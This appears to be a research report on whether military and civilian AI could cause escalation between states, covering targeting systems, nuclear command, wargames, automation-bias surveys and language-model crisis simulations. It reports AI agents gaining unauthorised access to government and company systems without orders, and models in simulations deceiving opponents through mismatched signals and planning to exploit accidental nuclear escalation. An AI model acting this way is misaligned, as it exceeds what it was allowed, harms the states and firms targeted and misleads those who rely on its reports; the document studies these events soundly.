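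Some software can also look for targets itself, with limited success. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, Military Times, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that Military Times spoke to claimed to leave the final strike to a person, but these companies have a reputation to protect, and their claims don't cover Russian drones or what soldiers do at the front. The article also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The version used in Iran may have been better.

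The Ukrainian operation with the clearest link to nuclear stability took place on 1 June 2025, when drones launched from trucks inside Russia damaged bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes under AI control. Russia attacked Ukrainian cities heavily within days and called this retaliation. Ukraine's leaders had chosen the raid and its targets, so any escalation was deliberate. The software made the raid more likely to succeed, but it did not cause an unintended attack.

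The Israeli military has described a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", that recommends targets in Gaza to its analysts. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported on a second system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. At that error rate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each name. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

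If the officers' account is right, a human approved each target but left most of the judgement to the software. That matters a great deal for safety and legality, but it is much weaker evidence about stability between states. Israel's opponent in Gaza was an armed group, and the main accusation against these systems is that they contributed to civilian deaths, not that they widened the war.

### Nuclear warning and command

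AI seems to have spread much less into nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They see the Pentagon concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for example on protecting command networks from cyberattack.

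According to Agahi, American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. If it works, it will give warning crews a merged picture like the one Maven already gives targeting staff.

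Former American officials expect AI to spread through these systems. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI will greatly improve warning and detection, and that only the decision to launch must stay with the president. Washington and Beijing have similarly pledged to keep nuclear use under human control. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from warning systems, where McGuire welcomes AI, and a president with sole authority to launch could still act on a machine's error.

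Much less is public about China. Lora Saalman, now at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Her observation is compatible with Scharre and Depp's assessment, since a very large military can make steady changes even in areas it treats as a low priority.

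There is even less evidence about Russia. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces said that Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, was still in service, but outsiders don't know whether Russia has since added machine learning to it. There is no public evidence that any of the three countries lets AI decide whether to launch, and very little evidence about how much AI shapes the information that would reach their leaders.

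### Civilian agents in government systems

The closest observed example of an AI acting against a state without a human choosing the act involved a company's system. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, assigned an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

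Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Canberra time:

- On 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, the agent got into the portal.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident during a review of past agent activity.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
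- On 11 September, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the news reached the prime minister's office.

The government therefore heard about the event 83 days after it happened, and the prime minister's office heard after about three months. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

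Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September and expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia set up a taskforce, opened a forensic investigation and began considering whether anyone had committed a crime. It treated the breach as a matter for regulators and perhaps the police, with no sign of a dispute with Washington.

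On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC said the agents had not accessed any non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its latest models, while President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to get into or interfere with federal, state and local government websites. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

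The Medicare breach shows that an AI system can do something to a foreign state without anyone ordering it, and that the system's owner may not know for weeks. The breach fits the definition of an accidental act well, since OpenAI chose the task but not the intrusion. It was not escalation, because there was no conflict to intensify.

Australia's calm response is a poor guide to how a rival would react. Australia is an American ally with no reason to suspect that Washington wanted its health statistics, and the company admitted responsibility before the government had noticed anything. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials would probably already be looking for an American attack. If an American company's agent gained the same access to a Chinese military network then, it could look like preparation for one. As with the patrol vessel, blaming the software would do little to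 resolve their suspicions.

The Straits Times reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, raises the same problem with autonomous military systems. In the same article, American and Chinese experts warn that leaders could have only minutes to decide. By comparison, OpenAI's explanation took 83 days to reach Canberra. Experts have proposed a hotline for AI incidents, but Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

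Sometimes nobody can say whose AI agent was behind an incident. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists two failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website, on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported the attempts to Canada on 28 September. It found them consistent with the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link them to the company.

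There is a little evidence that a rival might believe an AI system acted without orders. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company. ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident* reports that a newspaper published by China's science ministry relayed OpenAI's warning that agents can take dangerous actions no human told them to take. But the victim was American, so China risked nothing by believing this.

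### No confirmed case, and how much that is worth

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system causing escalation between states. The Associated Press timeline, which runs to 24 October 2026, lists break-ins at companies and government sites but no clash between governments.

This is mildly reassuring, but there have been few opportunities for such a case, so even a fairly accident-prone technology might not have produced one yet. In theory, the most dangerous interactions are between two automated forces reacting to each other in a crisis. Iran is not known to have had anything comparable to Maven, and the United States and China have not fought.

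Secrecy weakens the evidence further. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its Minab report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Many people who had worked on Maven were "remarkably tight-lipped" until recently, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Since early September the United States has also carried out limited strikes on Iran without announcing them, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). If a targeting error in one of those strikes had provoked an exchange of fire, the public might not know about the strike or the error. Companies can be slow to disclose incidents too. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal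 asked about it in September.

Governments that suffer an attack have more reason than the attacker to publicise it, as Iran did with Minab. But they usually see only the missile or the intrusion. Any evidence that software contributed is in the attacker's files, and the attacker may not have looked for it.

The lack of publicly known cases of AI-caused escalation is good evidence against dozens of hidden cases, but very weak evidence against two or three. Suppose each case had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none would be 0.8³, or about 51%, if there had been three cases, about 11% if there had been ten, and about 1% if there had been 20. The 20% is a guess, but any similar figure leads to the same conclusion.

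## What wargames and surveys with people found

Because there is no confirmed case of AI causing escalation between states, some researchers have asked people to act out a crisis. In these wargames, participants play the decision-makers in a fictional conflict under the organisers' rules. Other researchers run survey experiments, in which they give different groups slightly different versions of a scenario and compare their answers.

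### What a wargame can show

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) distinguishes the evidence in players' decisions from the evidence in the arguments they had while reaching them. The arguments are often more useful, because they show which considerations influenced the players and which never came up. Games can also reveal possibilities the organisers had missed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong recalls Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

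A wargame can't show how likely an outcome is. One game that ends in war is consistent with such crises always ending in war, but also with only half of them doing so. Hundreds of games would show only how often war breaks out in games, and there is very little to compare that with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises since 1945, so forecasters lack the data they would normally use to calibrate their estimates.

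### The RAND game

The best-known game on this subject comes from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was dominant, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

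An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, gives the main moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision support system, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China just watched.
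3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side was bewildered, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board. These were the first deaths.
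7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The list of moves only partly supports these claims. The lone destroyer is a good example of an opaque machine decision that confused an opponent. The attacks on uncrewed targets also fit the definition of inadvertent escalation, if China expected its rivals to tolerate them. But the first deaths resulted from a human decision to sink a crewed submarine, and none of these moves obviously depended on speed. Nothing in the list resembles the patrol vessel's shot at the cutter,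 which nobody chose to fire.

Nothing in RAND's summary suggests that working AI took part, so people presumably decided what each machine would do. If so, the game is much stronger evidence about how people react to strange behaviour by machines than about how machines would behave.

Players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The tactic doesn't seem to have worked in the Senkaku exercises.

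RAND's most useful idea is to separate the question of who makes the decisions from the question of who is in harm's way. According to the Sasakawa article, RAND considers escalation least likely when humans decide and machines do most of the fighting, which was roughly the American and Japanese approach. China gave many decisions to AI but still had people on its submarine, so its moves were harder to interpret and its losses harder to accept. But the safer approach left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which largely chose when to escalate. To avoid that position, a government might give its machines more authority, even if it understood the danger.

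RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. That caution is justified, because a single game can't show whether the same players would have reached the same outcome without AI. Human captains can also blockade ports and sink cargo ships.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Before RAND's game, Wong and her colleagues speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong says that once humans had died, "It was a different game." Lin-Greenberg directly tested this difference between losing robots and losing people.

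Lin-Greenberg begins with two real incidents. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents may have differed in other ways, so he designed wargames that were identical except for the aircraft.

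He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to draft a response for an American commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia has a territorial dispute with an American ally and shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

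All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force. They also joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew talked about resolve and recovering the bodies, and two of them sent forces into Katunia to recover them. But they also tried to limit the fighting. One team debated whether to destroy a whole company of missile launchers and settled on a single site.

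Seven teams are too few for most statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, the chance that exactly those three would get the crewed version is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They also favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been captured or rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

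Because drones carry no crew, their loss is easier to accept. This is a problem for the simple argument that drones cause escalation by making force easier to use. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Navy drone worth $130 million, far more than most crewed reconnaissance planes. President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

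But restraint after a loss may encourage the next attack. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of his wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. UNIDIR (2023) also warns that armed drones can lower the political threshold for using force, because they look less risky to the state using them. Some of the drone teams worried that restraint would invite more attacks. One threatened military retaliation for any further attack and planned to escort later drone flights with fighter jets, which could put pilots within range of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone. The game ended before Katunia responded. In RAND's game, similarly, China shot down uncrewed aircraft and the response killed a submarine's crew.

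Whether drones make escalation more or less common overall therefore depends on how often shootdowns happen and how often they lead to military strikes. In an invented example, 30% of shootdowns of crewed aircraft lead to strikes, compared with 10% of drone shootdowns. Drones would then reduce the number of strikes if they made shootdowns twice as common, but increase it if they made shootdowns four times as common. Lin-Greenberg's main games provide evidence only about how often shootdowns lead to strikes.

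His results also concern the loss of a machine, not an attack by one. The Predator in his study was unarmed and remotely piloted. When the patrol vessel fires on the cutter, the victims are two sailors, so his results give no reason to expect the sailors' government to show restraint.

States could also try to have fewer incidents. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop game by two think tanks, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then cheated. Their conclusion is an informed opinion, but the game did not test whether the rules would work.

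### Trusting the computer's advice

Escalation could also begin when an operator accepts a wrong identification, as the Patriot crew did before firing at the British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative, except that the Chinese and Russian ones covered only urban adults.

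In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so. This design lets them distinguish people who trusted the adviser too much, dropping a right answer because of wrong advice, from people who trusted it too little and kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

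The results depended on how much people already knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners know enough to feel confident but not enough to see their mistakes. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

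The experiment doesn't establish that knowledge of AI causes this pattern. Horowitz and Kahn assigned advisers at random, but participants came with their own backgrounds in AI, and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many other ways. If knowledge does cause the pattern, a short introductory course could make some operators worse by taking them from distrust to overconfidence.

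Results from members of the public may not apply to soldiers, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues thought the result could go either way, since officers might defer to software under pressure to act quickly, or their training might teach them when to question it. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the comparison group.

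This is encouraging, and it also weakens the earlier study's assumption that there was no reason to expect the public to do this task differently from military personnel. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say that they can't prove it. Timing could also explain the difference, because the public had taken the survey by June 2023, at least 23 months before the cadets, and many people gained experience with chatbots in between. So could nationality, because the public sample came from nine countries.

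Neither experiment tests what is probably the most dangerous situation, in which a system has been right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, whereas a warning officer might work with a reliable system for years.

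The experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which a person follows bad advice. In the other kind, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. If officials are right that staff expected Maven to flag the outdated record of the school in Minab, their failure to catch it was the second kind, and improving how people respond to advice would not have prevented that failure.

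Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. That may be too simple, because the crew probably didn't realise they had distorted the data, and people who think they are repeating what a computer showed them are hardly distrusting it.

### Believing that a machine made a mistake

A limited search found no experiment from 2024 to 2026 that tested whether officers, officials or the public would retaliate less if a rival blamed a deadly attack on its own software, and whether they would believe the explanation.

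Several studies come close to testing what people would want to do after another country's military AI killed someone. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries about uses of military AI that ranged from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, but it measured support for these uses, not reactions to a death. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played through a simulated crisis in which an AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese personnel, but the study's main purpose was to compare their choices with those of language models. Schwartz and Horowitz's British surveys asked about the risk of an accidental launch, but no accident had happened in their scenario.

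A good experiment would have to measure belief and retaliation separately. Let *q* be the share of people who believe the attack was an error, *a* the share of believers who still want to retaliate, and *d* the share of disbelievers who want to. Total support for retaliation is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Suppose *d*, the share of people who want to retaliate among those who don't believe the explanation, is 80%. If only 20% of people believe the explanation and 30% of them still want to retaliate, total support for retaliation is 70%. Total support is also 70% if 80% of people believe the explanation and 67.5% of them still want to retaliate. In the first case, the attacker should try to prove what happened, for example by sharing the weapon's records. In the second, proof would achieve little, and compensation or withdrawing the weapon might work better.

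The difference between Iran's reaction to the *Vincennes* and Britain's to the Patriot can't settle the question, because Britain was a US ally and Iran was not.

### What volunteers can tell us

The studies differ most in what they compare:

| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Players on the Chinese side and the American and allied side | Nothing, since there was one game | Whether AI changed the outcome |
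| Lin-Greenberg, games | 28 people with military experience | Drone or crewed aircraft | What the opponent would do next |
| Lin-Greenberg, survey | 158 American officers | Type of aircraft and the pilot's fate | What officers would decide after debating it |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Human or algorithm, and its described competence | The effect of long experience with a system |
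| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Whether the person was a cadet | Whether training explains the difference |

None of the participants faced real consequences for their decisions. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short deadlines may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis. This is a serious problem for RAND's game, because the players' boldness could explain much of the violence. It matters less for Lin-Greenberg's comparison, because the drone teams and the other teams faced equally low stakes.

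Lin-Greenberg's games are still a poor guide to how often real governments would strike. All three of his teams recommended strikes after losing four people in the game. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force, but President Nixon did not order strikes. The players were planners advising a commander, whereas a president also has to consider allies, voters and the country's other wars.

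Volunteers may also differ from people who don't respond. About 45% of the cadets Kahn and colleagues contacted completed the survey, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total. If cadets interested in AI were more likely to respond, the study may make West Point look better than it is.

The participants' nationality is probably a bigger limitation. Lin-Greenberg's officers and the West Point cadets all served the United States, and his teams' determination to recover their dead came partly from American military tradition. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed Chinese and Russian civilians, but asked them about identifying aircraft, not about retaliation. A crisis between the United States and China would depend just as much on Chinese officers, who might react quite differently to the same warning if Saalman is right about their priorities.

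## How language models behave in simulated crises

RAND could not replay its game to see whether the same crisis would have gone differently without AI. Researchers can easily replay a crisis with language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A researcher can describe a confrontation to a model, ask what a government should do, and repeat the question hundreds of times with one detail changed. The answers also show what a working AI system chooses, which RAND's game could not show.

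### How the simulations work

In most of these experiments, a model plays the leader of a country. It receives a description of the situation and chooses from a list of actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. The researchers' software works out the consequences, reports them to all the players and starts the next turn. Afterwards, the researchers score each action by severity.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early simulation with eight fictional countries named after colours. The same model played all eight for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a country could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. A second model summarised the consequences. The models were told that their actions would have real-world consequences, and the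 prompts never mentioned a simulation.

On one turn of a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was playing Red, a country whose rival, Purple, had acquired nuclear weapons. The model had to write its private reasoning before acting. It described Purple's weapons as a significant threat to Red's security and regional influence, and planned to strengthen Red's forces, cooperate with two other countries and attack Purple. It then increased Red's military capacity and launched a full nuclear attack.

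Rivera and colleagues sorted actions into six categories and gave each a score, which the models never saw. A de-escalatory action scored −2, an ordinary one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The scores follow the formula 2ˣ − 4, with x running from 1 to 6, so each step up the scale adds more than the one before. Red would need 30 de-escalatory actions to offset the score for its attack on Purple.

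### The experiments of 2024

Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began after an invasion, one began after a cyberattack, and one was neutral. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14-day simulation. The models also built up their armed forces in every scenario, even though the simulation rewarded disarmament with political stability and influence abroad. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

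The table gives the results for the neutral scenario. GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
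| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |

The average score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model was, and the shares of violent and nuclear actions are more informative. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although GPT-4 was never violent and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because the score adds up everything a country does, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions. A model that makes many small provocations can therefore outscore one that acts less often but sometimes does something catastrophic.

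Unlike the study by Rivera and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with people. National security experts and several language models played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on which model the researchers used and on whether they asked it to write out a discussion among the players or just to state the team's decision. The discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. A model may therefore be a poor substitute for experts' deliberations even where its answers match theirs.

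### Nuclear crises between rival models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

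On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

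For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude played a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits in which whoever held more territory at the end would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Claude predicted another conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had announced and carried out one on five turns in a row. GPT-5.2 wrote that using nuclear weapons was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike, numbered 450, and won.

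Payne reports that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, defined as any action numbered 450 or higher. The true figure may be a little lower, because this range also includes two threats of strategic attack. The 95% figure also makes nuclear use sound more routine than it was, since only between 4% and 11% of the 658 choices across all games were at this level. The lower end comes from the 28 such choices that Payne counts, all of which left the opponent a later turn to respond. The upper end assumes that both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, which would bring the total to 70. Even a small chance of nuclear use per choice becomes large over a long crisis. If each choice had an independent 5% chance of being nuclear, a game with 32 choices would have about an 81% chance of at least one nuclear choice.

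Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear actions, which ranged from signalling to attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

### Deception and accidents

Claude's actions roughly matched its signals on 72% of turns, GPT-5.2's on 75%, and Gemini's on only 50%. Claude usually signalled its low-level actions accurately, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this pattern as building trust in order to exploit it, and calls the models' deception spontaneous because nobody told them to deceive.

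Calling the deception "spontaneous" is a little strong, because the game asked separately for a public signal and a private action, which made deception an obvious option. The models' written explanations do describe plans to mislead, but Payne acknowledges that it is uncertain whether such explanations cause a model's choices or merely accompany them. Either way, an opponent who relied on Claude's signals would have been misled.

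Payne also built accidents into the game. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two. In one of these, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the software turned it into an attack on cities. GPT-5.2 had decided to use nuclear weapons but not to attack cities, and its opponent, Gemini, had no way to know that the final step was accidental.

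A side that had an accident could explain it in a public statement, but Payne quotes several models that planned to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. If an AI adviser gave a real government similar advice, the government might keep quiet about an accident when an explanation was most needed.

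### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, although half of them ended in victory well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached that level in every game. Claude went from six wins out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one, partly because it kept expecting restraint from GPT-5.2.

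The deadline may not explain the whole effect, because games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the prompt said that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, which threatened the government's destruction, it said that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. There is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered, since GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, even in the scenario that urged it to strike first.

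A more serious problem is that nobody could retaliate after the last turn. When GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon to win the mineral deposits, it wrote that this might invite retaliation, but the game ended before Claude could respond. Before the last turn, a side could also win outright with an all-out attack that gained it enough territory, unless the other side launched one on the same turn. The theory of crisis stability depends on the victim of a first strike being able to hit back, which these rules often prevented. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a deadline can greatly change a model's behaviour than that a model would start a nuclear war to meet a deadline.

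### Asking a model for advice

A government is more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in charge. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested models as advisers by asking them to recommend actions in foreign-policy scenarios. The recommendations differed widely between models and depended on which country was asking.

Jensen, who led that work, then studied nuclear policy with a larger team. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios. In the half that concerned escalation, a model had to choose one of five recommendations: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team varied the country receiving the advice and the wording of the scenario, shuffled the order of the options, and asked every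 question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The combined rates for threats and use are well below the 40% that random choice among the five options would give, but recommending a nuclear threat in one answer out of ten is still a lot for an adviser.

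The advice depended heavily on which country was asking. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers to North Korea and 10% of answers to the United States, in otherwise identical situations. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Jensen and colleagues closely read a small sample of answers, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

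The benchmark also asked whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM and Gemini recommended against it about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 recommended cooperation in 59% and 56% of answers. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms control more often than most. The models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a few of these questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and all 14 answers proposed cooperation with conditions. The two-option format therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent opposition to arms control.

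### Average aggressiveness and inconsistency

A model can be dangerous because it often recommends force or because nobody knows when it will. The average of its recommendations doesn't show which of these problems is present.

Suppose two models each recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of their answers. The first always does so in the same 20 scenarios out of 100, while the second has a 20% chance of doing so in every scenario. Testing the first model once on each scenario would identify the 20 that lead to threats. The same test would reveal the second model's 20% rate, but not whether its next answer would recommend a threat. If a tester asked the second model the same question five times, there would be a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no nuclear threat.

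Real models fall between these extremes. Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of escalation questions. For 24% of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent. It gave such mixed answers to 42% of questions, and these questions produced 78% of its nuclear recommendations. Its high rate of nuclear recommendations was therefore mostly due to chance variation between answers.

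A model's inconsistency between runs of the same scenario affects its predictability more directly than its average aggressiveness does. If a model were reliably aggressive in certain situations, its users could learn to discount its advice there or stop using it, and an adversary could learn what to expect. If its advice varies by chance, even someone who knows the situation perfectly can't be sure what it will recommend.

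A consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini gave the same answer all five times for 72% of escalation questions, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. A model that is consistent under one set of conditions may also behave differently under another. GPT-5.2 could reasonably have seemed the most cautious of Payne's three models in games without deadlines, but it was less cautious in games with them.

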